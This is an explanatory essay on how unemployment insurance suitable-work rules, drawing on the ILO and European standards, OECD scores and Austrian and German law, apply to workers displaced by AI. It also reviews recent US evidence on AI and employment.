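# Suitable-Work Rules in Unemployment Insurance and Job Loss from AI

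## What a suitable-work rule is and what it is for

Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs, on condition that they look for work and accept suitable offers. A suitable-work rule determines which offers a claimant must accept and which she may turn down without losing benefit. Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job after twelve years because her firm now keeps its accounts with AI. Three weeks into her claim, the employment office offers her a job packing orders in a warehouse, at two-thirds of her old pay and an hour from home. If she refuses, a caseworker, and perhaps later a tribunal, must decide whether the warehouse job is suitable work for her. If it is, she faces a sanction, which means she loses benefit for some weeks or for good.

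In an ordinary downturn, the bookkeeper can argue that other firms still hire bookkeepers and ask for time to find a job at one. She may not be able to make that argument after AI displacement (the loss of a job, or of the chance to be hired into one, because AI now does the work). Immervoll and Knotz (2018) compared benefit rules in about 40 countries in *How Demanding Are Activation Requirements for Jobseekers?* and noted that digitalisation might require governments to revise conditions they had designed around stable employment.

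### How unemployment insurance works

Employers and employees pay contributions into a fund, and some countries add tax money. A worker earns the right to benefit by building up a minimum record of contributions. In Immervoll and Knotz's example, a typical requirement is 12 months of contributions in the 24 months before the job loss. The office calculates the benefit from the worker's reference earnings, meaning her pay over some past period.

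The *Convention concerning Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment* (1988), usually known as Convention 168, sets a minimum amount and duration for unemployment benefits. This treaty from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, has been in force since 1991 and binds the states that ratify it. An earnings-related benefit must replace at least half of previous earnings, although a state may cap the amount. A state may stop this initial benefit after 26 weeks in each spell of unemployment, or after 39 weeks in any 24 months. To receive it, the claimant must be capable of work, available for it and actually seeking it.

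A claimant who uses up her insurance benefit, which is called exhaustion, may move to the assistance tier. The benefit there is lower and usually means-tested, so a partner's wage or some savings can disqualify her. Immervoll and Knotz found that conditions on claimants were stricter in the assistance tier in about 30 per cent of the countries that reported on both tiers, typically because claimants had to be available for more kinds of work or search harder. In about 20 per cent, the insurance tier was stricter, mostly because of its sanctions. A bookkeeper who turns down other work until exhaustion may therefore have less income and be able to refuse fewer jobs.

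Many jobseekers never come under these rules because they receive no unemployment benefits. *How demanding are activation requirements for jobseekers?*, a data portal run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that fewer than 40 per cent of jobseekers receive them in most OECD countries. A graduate who cannot find a first job because AI now does the junior work, for example, has no contribution record and so cannot claim unemployment insurance. Article 26 of the ILO convention helps only a little. It requires states to pay social benefits to at least three of ten groups of jobseekers, which include young people who have finished their studies and people who used to be self-employed. But each state chooses which groups to cover, and it may opt out of this part of the treaty when it ratifies.

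### Why the law limits refusals and why it permits some

The case for limiting refusals starts with how little a claimant may gain financially from taking a lower-paid job. Suppose the bookkeeper earned 2,400 a month. Her benefit at the ILO minimum is 1,200, and the warehouse job pays 1,600. Packing full-time would leave her only 400 a month better off, before bus fares, so she loses little by waiting while the fund pays her benefit. If she has a duty to accept the job, refusing it also costs her the 1,200 a month for as long as the sanction lasts.

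Suitable-work rules can also be defended as serving the claimant's own interest. Immervoll and Knotz cite a large body of research in which longer spells out of work reduce people's chances of finding a job and damage their finances and health. They add that the rule would have a use even if it changed nobody's job search, because it deters claims from people who do not really want a job and so lets the government spend more on those who do. It can also deter people whom the benefit is meant for, and this trade-off exists at any level of strictness.

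The argument for letting claimants refuse some jobs is that it can lead to a better match between worker and job. A bookkeeper with twelve years of experience can use little of it in a warehouse, and the longer she packs boxes, the less a future employer will value that experience. Many countries let claimants refuse work outside their occupation or at lower pay. Immervoll and Knotz write that this is often a deliberate attempt to protect earlier investment in skills and prevent downward mobility.

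The rule also matters to other workers. The National Employment Law Project's *Suitable Work* (2023), a brief from an American group that campaigns for workers, argues that forcing claimants into substandard jobs pushes down pay and conditions for everyone in the area. US federal law contains the same idea, barring states from withdrawing benefit from someone who refuses a job on terms substantially less favourable than those prevailing locally for similar work.

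Two economic models from 1999 formalize the matching argument. In *Efficient Unemployment Insurance*, Daron Acemoglu and Robert Shimer consider workers who dislike risk. Without insurance, these workers apply for low-paid jobs that are easy to get, and firms respond by creating such jobs and investing little in them. Insured workers can risk applying for better-paid jobs that are harder to get, so firms create more productive ones. Unemployment rises, but with a moderate benefit so does total output.

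In *Unemployment vs. Mismatch of Talents*, Ramon Marimon and Fabrizio Zilibotti simulated two economies that differed only in their unemployment insurance. Both experienced the same technological shock, which made a poor match between worker and job more costly. In the insured economy, workers became choosier and unemployment doubled. In the uninsured economy, unemployment did not change, but productivity grew less and wage inequality rose more.

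Neither model includes a suitable-work test. Both vary the benefit, and applying their results to the rule is an inference, based on the idea that insurance can pay for a selective search only if the claimant is allowed to be selective. The value of being selective depends on which vacancies exist. If AI leaves nearby jobs that use most of what the bookkeeper knows, Marimon and Zilibotti's result is a reason to give her time to find one. If AI has eliminated both bookkeeping and related work, waiting longer won't help her find a better match. The remaining reasons to let her refuse work would then be to keep up her income and to defend local wages.

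### The usual tests and why many of them loosen

Most laws divide suitability into several tests. The occupation test compares the offered job with the old one. In many countries it takes the form of an occupational protection period, the first weeks or months of a claim, when the claimant may refuse some or all jobs outside her old occupation. The pay test often uses a wage floor, the lowest pay at which an offer counts as suitable, usually a share of past earnings or a multiple of the benefit. The distance test uses a commuting limit, the longest daily journey she must accept. A claimant can usually also refuse work that her health rules out, work that she cannot combine with caring for children or relatives, or a job whose regular holder is on strike. The strike test mainly protects the strikers, since without it the benefit office would be supplying their replacements.

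In most of the countries that Immervoll and Knotz surveyed, claimants could insist on their old occupation or wage only in part or only for a limited time. The Netherlands, for instance, cut the time from twelve months to six in 2015. The rule's two purposes explain this pattern fairly well. Early in a claim, a good match may still turn up, and the fund has paid little in benefits. After half a year without an offer, the claimant and her caseworker have learned that such jobs are scarce, and both the cost to the fund and the harm from long unemployment have grown. The health, care and strike tests have no comparable reason to loosen, because a longer claim does not make a job any more suitable for someone with a back injury, for example.

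According to the National Employment Law Project, 14 US states widen the range of jobs that count as suitable the longer a claimant is unemployed. It thinks this is a mistake because every state already caps the number of weeks it will pay benefits. This objection is strong where benefits last only a few months, because the cap limits how long a claimant can collect them while waiting for a better job, but it is weaker where benefits can last a year or two.

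These timetables have another weakness when AI displaces workers, because they use elapsed time as a rough substitute for evidence about the old occupation. That evidence may exist on the first day of the claim if AI has eliminated the occupation. If AI has only reduced the number of jobs, good vacancies may still appear, but too rarely for six months to be a fair test.

### The international minimum

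The first paragraph of Article 21 of the ILO convention permits a state to refuse, withdraw, suspend or reduce benefit when a claimant turns down suitable employment. The second lists the factors the state must consider in judging suitability: age, length of service in the former occupation, acquired experience, length of unemployment, the labour market situation, the effect of the job on personal and family life, and whether the vacancy results directly from a labour dispute. States must weigh these factors "under prescribed conditions and to an appropriate extent", where "prescribed" means laid down by or under national law. So a ratifying state has to consider the bookkeeper's twelve years of service, but Article 21 does not fix how much weight they carry, and it contains no wage floor or protection period.

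The labour market factor could count for or against her. A caseworker might take the lack of bookkeeping vacancies as proof that she should widen her search at once, or as a reason to offer her training first. Offering training would fit Article 8, under which states must endeavour to set up special employment programmes for disadvantaged groups, including workers affected by structural change.

The European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty, sets a more protective standard. A committee of independent experts, the European Committee of Social Rights, judges whether states comply with the Charter. According to the Council of Europe's *Digest of the Case Law of the European Committee of Social Rights* (2022), the committee interprets the Charter's right to social security as giving an unemployed person "a reasonable initial period" in which she can refuse a job or training offer that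 does not match her previous skills without losing benefit. The Digest does not specify the period in weeks, and as a secretariat's summary it does not bind the committee. The website Social Protection and Human Rights' *Rules for adequate unemployment benefits in Denmark* reports that the committee found Denmark fell short of this standard because Danish law gave claimants no such period.

A second argument starts from the freedom to choose one's work. In the *General Introduction* to its 2012 conclusions, the European Committee of Social Rights held that the loss of benefit may restrict this freedom where a person must take any job or lose her income, and it listed the kinds of job it had in mind. The list, which took account of a 2009 guide to suitable employment by Council of Europe experts, is much more specific about pay and distance than Article 21. The committee also required that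 claimants be able to challenge the loss of benefit in court.

| Matter | ILO Convention 168, Article 21 | European Committee of Social Rights, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation and skills | Length of service; acquired experience | Job needs skills far below the claimant's own |
| Pay | Not listed | Well below previous salary; below the minimum wage or agreed scale; unreasonably far below the benefit |
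| Distance | Not listed | Unreasonable journey, given travel time, transport and hours away from home |
| Health | Not listed | Job demands health or abilities the claimant lacks, or breaches safety rules |
| Care and family | Effect on personal and family situation | Journey conflicts with family duties; forced move without housing or proper care arrangements |
| Labour dispute | Vacancy results directly from a stoppage | Offer results from a current dispute |
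| Age, time and labour market | All three listed | Not listed |

This list gives the bookkeeper a good argument for refusing the warehouse job, based on skills and probably on pay. But the committee assesses states' law and practice, through national reports and collective complaints. It will not decide her claim, so she has to rely on her own country's law.

### How the OECD scores national rules

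The OECD compares these laws by scoring their strictness from 1 (least strict) to 5 (most strict). *Comparative assessment of activation requirements for unemployment and minimum income benefit recipients* (Mroczka, Pacifico and Chen, 2025) updates the record of the rules and their scores to 2024 for insurance, assistance and minimum-income benefits.

Immervoll and Knotz set out the method in full, with data for 2017. Governments answer a questionnaire about their rules, and the researchers code the answers into eleven items, each scored from 1 to 5. For the first refusal of a job, for example, a sanction of up to four weeks scores 1, one of ten to fourteen weeks scores 3, and the loss of all remaining benefit scores 5. The items fall into groups with equal weight:

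- **Availability for work** (one third): availability during training and other programmes, occupation and pay, distance, and other valid reasons for refusal, at one twelfth each.
- **Job search** (one third): how often claimants must report their search and how fully they must document it, at one sixth each.
- **Sanctions** (one third): one ninth for leaving a job voluntarily, and one eighteenth each for a first and a repeated refusal of a job and for a first and a repeated refusal of a programme.

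The suitable-work tests therefore make up only a quarter of the total score, and occupation and pay together make up a twelfth. The overall score can mislead, and the separate items are a better guide for a displaced worker. In 2017 Hungary was among the four most lenient countries overall, yet its claimants could not refuse a job for being outside their occupation or for paying less than their old one.

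The scores also depend on how accurately governments describe their own law. In the 2014 round, the Czech Republic and Romania received the highest possible score for demands on geographical mobility. Immervoll and Knotz cut both scores to 1 after it emerged that neither country had such a requirement in law.

Even an accurate score measures only the statute, not how it is enforced. Two countries can apply the same text differently, and one country may apply it less strictly in a recession, when each caseworker has more claimants. Japanese law in 2017 gave claimants no explicit right to refuse jobs outside their usual occupation, as far as Immervoll and Knotz could establish, but in practice employment offices were unlikely to send them to jobs that did not match their preferences.

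## How AI takes jobs away and what work is left

The case for making the bookkeeper take the warehouse job is stronger if she has little chance of finding anything better. Her chances depend partly on how employers cut jobs when AI takes over the work. A firm that needs fewer bookkeepers can dismiss some, leave posts empty when people quit, or stop recruiting. Only dismissals create claimants straight away, but the other two also hurt a dismissed bookkeeper, because they leave fewer jobs for her to apply for. Most of the recent evidence comes from the United States, and it suggests that AI has reduced vacancies more than it has increased dismissals.

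### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers usually start from an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) matched such scores to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample leaves out firms that closed, so it probably overstates growth, but it shows no sign of job losses across the economy.

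Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The cause was weaker hiring, since young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

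Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. They found that young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cut this to 9 points, and also allowing for interest rates and home working cut it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurts graduates in general could produce the same gap, though AI could itself be what is hurting them.

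Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the pattern is new. Using official US industry data, they measured how far young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen relative to other industries, then subtracted the same measure for workers aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent on this combined measure. The same calculation gives falls of about 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 per cent for the 2008–09 recession, both long before generative AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those episodes, whereas this time their employment held up. Meng and Chen conclude that the data are consistent with young people finding it harder to get exposed jobs, but cannot show that AI is the cause.

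*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay in the American online magazine The Argument, points out that the decline began almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when few companies knew how to use it commercially. This timing is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the first part of the decline, but it does not explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026.

Studies with data on which firms adopted AI come closer to isolating its effect, but their findings differ. Meng and Chen report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger linked adoption to slower hiring of junior staff, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment in Denmark due to adoption. These comparisons can still mislead because firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

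### Unemployment and insurance claims

Employment can fall in some occupations without raising unemployment, because people can take other jobs, return to study or stop looking for work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, nor any significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. These results do not contradict the payroll findings, because a graduate who wanted a junior accounting job and now works in a café counts as employed.

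New US unemployment insurance claims were running at about 211,000 a week in 2026, roughly the same as just before the pandemic, according to the National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). But this total could hide losses in particular occupations. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) compares claims with occupations' exposure to AI. The California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026) reports the results to May 2026. There was no statewide surge in layoffs in highly exposed jobs, but claims had risen among college-educated workers in those jobs, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claims from similarly educated workers in less exposed jobs had not risen in the same way.

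Because both groups were college-educated, a general slump in demand for graduates cannot easily explain the difference. But a slump in the technology industry could. It is also impossible to tell from the exposure scores why any particular employer cut jobs. TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge* adds that claims data miss workers who never file or who quickly find another job.

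*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) tested AI exposure scores against monthly records from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020. Individual scores were poor predictors of which occupations had a high risk of unemployment. A combination of scores did much better, explaining a further 18 per cent of the variation in risk after accounting for education, skills, season and region. The records end before ChatGPT, so the study cannot measure the effect of generative AI, but it gives benefit offices a reason not to treat a single published score as proof that a claimant's occupation has no future.

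### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of lost work comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Irwin and Brown's account of the report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

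This method cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that slowed hiring. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The figure also doesn't mean that 1.5 million people are out of work, since many may have found jobs elsewhere in the economy. Job advertisements provide somewhat more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. But these industries may also differ from the rest in other ways.

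### People who have no claim

If AI displaces people mainly by reducing the number of vacancies, many of those affected will be graduates and other newcomers who cannot claim unemployment insurance because they have no contribution record. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that state systems in the United States exclude almost all entry-level workers, and that about 1.2 million Americans completed a bachelor's degree in 2024. Self-employed people, of whom there were about 16.5 million in 2025, usually have no claim either. For example, a freelance translator whose clients switch to AI loses her income without losing a job in the legal sense.

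Suitable-work tests under unemployment insurance do not apply to people who have never worked. They have no benefit to lose by refusing a job or to live on while they look for a better one. An accounting graduate may therefore have to take a warehouse job at once to pay the rent, while a bookkeeper with twelve years of contributions can argue that the job is unsuitable. In countries where unemployment assistance is open to people without a contribution record, a caseworker may have to judge what work is suitable for the graduate, but cannot make the usual comparisons with previous occupation and pay because the graduate has neither.

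The gap also distorts the evidence, because claims records contain only people who claim. Asking workers directly does not solve the problem. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it. People whose first job never existed would be missing from the 3 per cent, because they had no job to lose. It is also unclear how well insurance serves exposed workers who do qualify. The California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* project is studying whether they claim as often and for as long as other workers, but has not yet published results.

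### Slow decline, collapse and general scarcity

The jobs offered to a claimant depend on how many vacancies remain in their old occupation and how many exist elsewhere. Few data exist on the offers that AI-displaced claimants receive, so much of what follows is inferred from the wider labour market.

In a **slow decline**, an occupation loses jobs over several years, but employers still have vacancies because people retire or move on. The most exposed US occupations, taken together, had not reached this stage by mid-2026, when they still employed slightly more people than in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment in exposed occupations was already falling. In such a decline, the bookkeeper's employment office could still send her to other bookkeeping jobs or to related work such as payroll. The pay would probably be close to her old pay, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues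 found that employers had adjusted the number of workers rather than basic pay. Her commute might be longer, because there would be fewer vacancies near her home. A 24-year-old with two years' experience may find hardly any openings in an occupation where a 45-year-old can still get interviews.

In a **collapse**, nearly all vacancies in the occupation disappear while other employers are still hiring. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates what this other work might be in the United States over the next decade. It projects growth mainly in health care, construction and management, with about 60 per cent of growing employment in the top two-fifths of the pay scale. More than 70 per cent of declining employment is in the bottom two-fifths, mostly in office support, retail and logistics. The new jobs would therefore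 pay more on average than the old ones.

But few displaced workers could start those jobs right away. About 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and only one in seven workers who must move to other work could do so with little or no retraining. Without retraining, the bookkeeper's offers would probably come from warehouses, shops and less skilled care work. Her pay would probably fall, and a well-paid programmer's would fall further. She might also have to change work again before long, because logistics and retail are also declining.

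The location of the remaining work may suit people who lose jobs to AI better than the pay does. Most towns have shops and nursing homes, so the commute may be short. Quartz reported that health care and related care work accounted for 124,000 of the just over 130,000 jobs the US economy added in one month. But very little shop or care work can be done from home, so a bookkeeper who worked remotely would have to start commuting.

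**General scarcity** means there are too few jobs across the economy, so changing occupation no longer solves the problem. Job offers would be rare, and more of them would probably be temporary or part-time. With many applicants for each vacancy, employers could pay less even for work that had not changed. The remaining vacancies might be far from where displaced workers live, and moving to another town would help less than it does in a local slump. Benefit offices would have more claimants and fewer jobs to send them to.

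These situations can occur at the same time. Bookkeeping jobs might decline slowly while translation jobs fall sharply, and an isolated town might have too few jobs of any kind while a nearby city is short of workers.

### Will jobs become scarce everywhere?

The strongest argument for expecting a general scarcity of work is that AI may eventually do almost everything people can do. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. A reader commenting on The Argument's essay points out that workers could no longer do this if AI could do any job for less than it costs to feed and house a person. Economists might reply that people would still have work, because computing capacity is limited and its owners would use it where it is most valuable. But that work might not pay enough to live on.

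Jobs could also become scarce well before AI can do everything, if it displaces people faster than they can retrain. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million US workers may need to leave declining occupations, or as many as 16 million if automation spreads quickly. Some jobs would stay vacant, but workers without the right credentials could not get them. Economic growth might not help office workers much either. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that finance, information and business services have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

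The case against mass unemployment from AI rests partly on history. The Argument's essay cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that industrial robots reduced US employment between 1990 and 2007, yet mass unemployment did not follow. When telephone companies automated their switchboards, existing operators suffered, but later generations of workers found other occupations. Predictions about particular jobs can also be badly wrong. A decade ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist, but the profession is now more popular than ever.

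Current data also suggest that work is not generally scarce. Employment outside white-collar work has grown, and new insurance claims are low. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) describes mounting evidence in September 2026 that the US labour market's recovery had regained momentum. Ramírez and colleagues think the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Fairlie and Wu note that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

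This is good evidence that general scarcity had not begun in the United States by the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. The historical examples all come from periods when there was plenty of work that machines could not do, so they are reassuring only if that remains true. A suitable-work rule written today has to handle both slow decline and collapse, and it would be unwise to assume that every claimant will always have another job to go to.

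## Deciding whether a claimant may wait for work in the old occupation

In countries with an occupational protection period, a bookkeeper may be able to refuse a warehouse job for a while because it isn't bookkeeping. Germany has no such period. Austria's lasts 100 days, but it comes with a condition that may remove the protection from claimants whose occupation AI has ended.

In the first months, the warehouse job would fall below both countries' wage floors regardless of occupation, because it pays two-thirds of her old wage. So suppose the warehouse raises its offer from 1,600 to 2,200 a month, close to her old 2,400, and the only remaining objection is the difference in occupation.

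### Austria: the old occupation and the hundred days

The rule is in section 9 of Austria's Unemployment Insurance Act, which the legal database JUSLINE reproduces in *Art. 2 § 9 AlVG Arbeitswilligkeit*. In the first 100 days of insurance benefit, a job outside the claimant's previous field is unsuitable if it would make future employment in the previous occupation substantially harder. A job outside the field that would not do this is suitable from the first day. For example, a bookkeeper would probably have to accept payroll work, even though it may be outside her field, because a year of it would be unlikely to deter a firm from hiring her as a bookkeeper.

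A caseworker must first decide what the claimant's old occupation is. The section does not define the term, and much of the detail comes from the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (VwGH), Austria's highest administrative court. In VwGH (1998), a ruling on an earlier version of the rule, the court held that both formal qualifications and skills acquired and proved in practice can support protection. A bookkeeper who learned the work on the job over twelve years therefore has an occupation to protect, even without a diploma.

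A recent diploma may count for less than a claimant expects. In *I419 2317005-1/12E* (2025), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the federal court that hears appeals against benefit decisions, heard the case of a man in his early twenties who had trained for five years as a mechanical engineering technician. He worked until January 2024, then spent a year on a training benefit and took an online course in project management. Less than 100 days after his unemployment benefit began, the employment office sent him a technician's job drawing parts, building prototypes and checking quality. He did not apply, because he was planning to start a business.

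The court upheld the loss of 42 days' benefit, finding that the job matched his abilities and training. It did not discuss the protection period and had little reason to, since he did not object to the job itself and the work was in the occupation he had trained for. But the case suggests that if someone retrains when AI arrives and then loses her job, the office may still treat the occupation she was trying to leave as her old one.

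The next step is to count the claimant's 100 protected days. The public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), tells its staff how to do so in *Bundesrichtlinie zum Verfahren nach den §§ 9, 10 Arbeitslosenversicherungsgesetz (AlVG)* (2025). The count starts on the first day of benefit, which may be later than the first day of unemployment. If the claimant must wait for benefit because of how her last job ended, or because her employer paid her for unused holiday, the waiting time does not count towards the 100 days. Time under a sanction does count, so a six-week sanction at the start of a claim leaves her with 58 protected days.

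The 100 days start again only when a claimant earns a new entitlement. If the bookkeeper takes a short temporary job, loses it and resumes the rest of her old claim, the count continues from where it stopped. The protection ends after the hundredth day and does not apply in the assistance tier.

### Austria: comparing the jobs and showing the harm

The caseworker decides whether an offered job lies outside the old field by comparing the work done in the two jobs. In VwGH (2011), which concerned an offer from a temporary employment agency, the court held that the Act protects a claimant's type of activity but gives no right to a particular type of employer. So the bookkeeper cannot refuse an agency job on occupational grounds if the agency would send her out to keep accounts.

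The condition about harm also depends on the new job's daily tasks. Under VwGH (1997), the authority must ask which of the claimant's knowledge and skills the job needs. A job can harm her return to her occupation if it consists only of minor tasks from that occupation that do not require its core skilled knowledge. For example, a job opening the post and filing invoices could harm a bookkeeper's return even if it is in an accounts department.

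The court has also accepted, in skilled workers' favor, that employers do not readily offer skilled posts to people who have been working as unskilled helpers. It first said this about a painter who had been offered work as a painter's helper, and in VwGH (2000) it applied the same reasoning to a skilled forestry worker. The bookkeeper would face the same reluctance from employers after working in a warehouse.

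According to VwGH (1994), the claimant must still show concretely herself how the job would make later work in her occupation substantially harder, and the AMS instructions repeat this. Two older cases in JUSLINE's collection contain examples of such arguments. In one, a woman who had been a business adviser at a chamber of agriculture for more than 15 years objected to shop work, arguing that nobody would hire her as an adviser again after she had worked as a sales assistant. In the other, an office clerk objected to unskilled manual work, arguing that any future employer would notice it and become suspicious.

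According to the AMS instructions, claimants usually don't know about this protection, so staff must check whether it applies before imposing a sanction, even if nobody has raised it. This safeguard comes late. Unless an offer is plainly unsuitable from the start, the office examines suitability only after the claimant has refused the offer and sanction proceedings have begun. The bookkeeper must therefore decide whether to refuse the warehouse job before the office tells her whether she may.

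### When there is no occupation to go back to

Now suppose that, because of AI, no firm will ever hire a bookkeeper again. Warehouse work cannot make it harder for the claimant to return to bookkeeping if she cannot return at all, so a literal reading of the Austrian condition would give her no protection, even on the first day. A claimant whose occupation is only going through a bad year would be protected for 100 days, despite having lost less.

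This is an inference from the wording, and some Austrian legal sources support it while others count against it. The government's notes to the 2004 bill that introduced the 100 days, *464 der Beilagen XXII. GP*, support it. According to the notes, the government chose a fixed period because occupations were changing ever faster and because experience showed that most people who return to their old field do so within that time. The government also wrote that no valuable time should be lost when it is already certain that a claimant has no prospect of returning, and that offices were already handling such cases this way with the claimants' agreement.

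An earlier judgment, VwGH (2000), reached the opposite conclusion. It concerned a gamekeeper and forest warden who had refused work as a forestry labourer. The authority argued that his chances in his own occupation were poor and that long unemployment would harm him more than the labouring job. The court held that this argument could not remove the protection while he was still drawing insurance benefit. Even if he had no foreseeable prospect of work in his occupation, the authority had to assume that a suitable vacancy would eventually appear and ask whether the labouring job would make it harder for him to get it. The likelihood of such a vacancy did not matter until he had exhausted his benefit.

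If that approach still holds, the bookkeeper keeps her 100 days. The caseworker must imagine a bookkeeping vacancy and ask whether the employer would prefer someone who had not spent the past year packing boxes. But the court was applying an older version of the Act, which protected the occupation for as long as insurance benefit lasted and took poor prospects into account only afterwards. The current Act still refers to a substantially harder return but does not mention prospects. A court could conclude that the legislature wanted claimants with no hope of returning to their occupation to lose protection early, which is the reading the notes support. It could also conclude that the legislature, having already cut the protection to 100 days, would have said so if it wanted to cut it further.

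The second conclusion seems a little stronger, because the notes are not law and the court has already explained what the key words mean. But the gamekeeper's occupation still existed, and a judge who would assume a vacancy in an occupation with few openings might refuse to assume one in an occupation that has disappeared.

The court has at least noticed that an occupation can run out of jobs. VwGH (2025), a December ruling, compares the rules on suitable work with those on disability. It describes claimants in poor health whom the law regards as fit for work because they can still do the occupation they learned, although few or no jobs in it are left. There may be no job in Austria, vacant or filled, that is suitable for such a person. The court says the 100-day protection can narrow the choice of jobs even further. The passage does not make clear whether the protection lapses once the occupation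 has no jobs left.

The government's notes refer to cases in which the lack of any prospect is certain. A slow decline would not meet that standard, and a forecast based only on a single exposure score should not either. An office that wanted to rely on the literal reading would need stronger evidence, such as a long record showing vacancies in the occupation falling to almost nothing.

Under either reading, the condition protects only a return to the previous occupation, while a person displaced by AI may need protection for a move to a related one. The bookkeeper's best chance might be a job in tax advice or auditing, and a year in a warehouse could hurt that chance as much as her chance of returning to bookkeeping. The Act does not address this harm. The notes to the bill recommend training for claimants who have to change direction and have little hope of finding appropriate work soon,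 and they say that the office should not send these claimants to less skilled work during the training or for a reasonable time afterwards. This would help someone in a collapsed occupation more than 100 days of waiting, but it is only a statement of intent, and a claimant could not enforce it as easily as the protection period.

### Germany: from skill levels to pay

In Germany, the bookkeeper would have to accept the warehouse job at 2,200 a month on the first day. Under section 140 of the Third Book of the Social Code, a job is not unsuitable merely because the claimant did not train for it or has never done it. The federal employment agency tells its staff in *Fachliche Weisungen Arbeitslosengeld* (2022) that the provision contains no occupational protection. A claimant's qualifications count only if they raised her past pay, which the office uses to calculate the wage floor.

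German law on this question has changed several times, and Dieter Schäfer traces the earlier history in *Kriterien der Zumutbarkeit von Erwerbstätigkeit als arbeitsmarktpolitisches Regulativ*, an essay from the early 1980s. Under a decree of November 1918, unemployed people had to accept suitable work outside their occupation and home town if it paid the usual local wage and did not damage their health or leave their family without support. The insurance law of 1927 also allowed them to refuse work because of their training, previous work or future career. In 1969 parliament replaced such lists with the term "suitable employment" so that officials and courts could adapt it to changing values. The responsible committee agreed that claimants could not limit themselves to their own occupation and related ones.

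The federal employment agency then tried to make the term precise in a 1978 circular, which sorted claimants into three levels: university graduates, people with vocational training, and everyone else. After about six months of unsuccessful efforts to place a claimant, work one level down became suitable. After about twelve months, a graduate could be required to take unskilled work. The bookkeeper, if she had vocational training, could have refused the warehouse job for about six months, regardless of any change in demand for bookkeepers.

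An amendment to the law removed the circular in 1979, and the agency's board adopted a new order (*Anordnung*) that October. According to a summary by the agency's research institute, IAB, the order required a judgment in each case. A long spell of unemployment could widen the range of suitable jobs only if the office had tried many kinds of placement, training had opened no new possibilities and nothing better was likely to come up soon. An unfavourable job was unsuitable if it would make a return to the earlier work substantially harder. This condition is almost the same as the Austrian one and would have raised the same question about an occupation with no future.

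A new order in 1982 soon brought back skill levels, setting up five and again moving claimants down from one to the next as their unemployment went on. The employment law reform of 1997 abolished these levels too and replaced them with pay thresholds. The reform was part of a package meant to cut spending and move claimants into work faster, and dropping the levels served both aims by making many more vacancies suitable early in a claim. Pay is also easier to check than skill, because officials can look up a claimant's past earnings in their files but can argue for a long time about which level a job belongs to.

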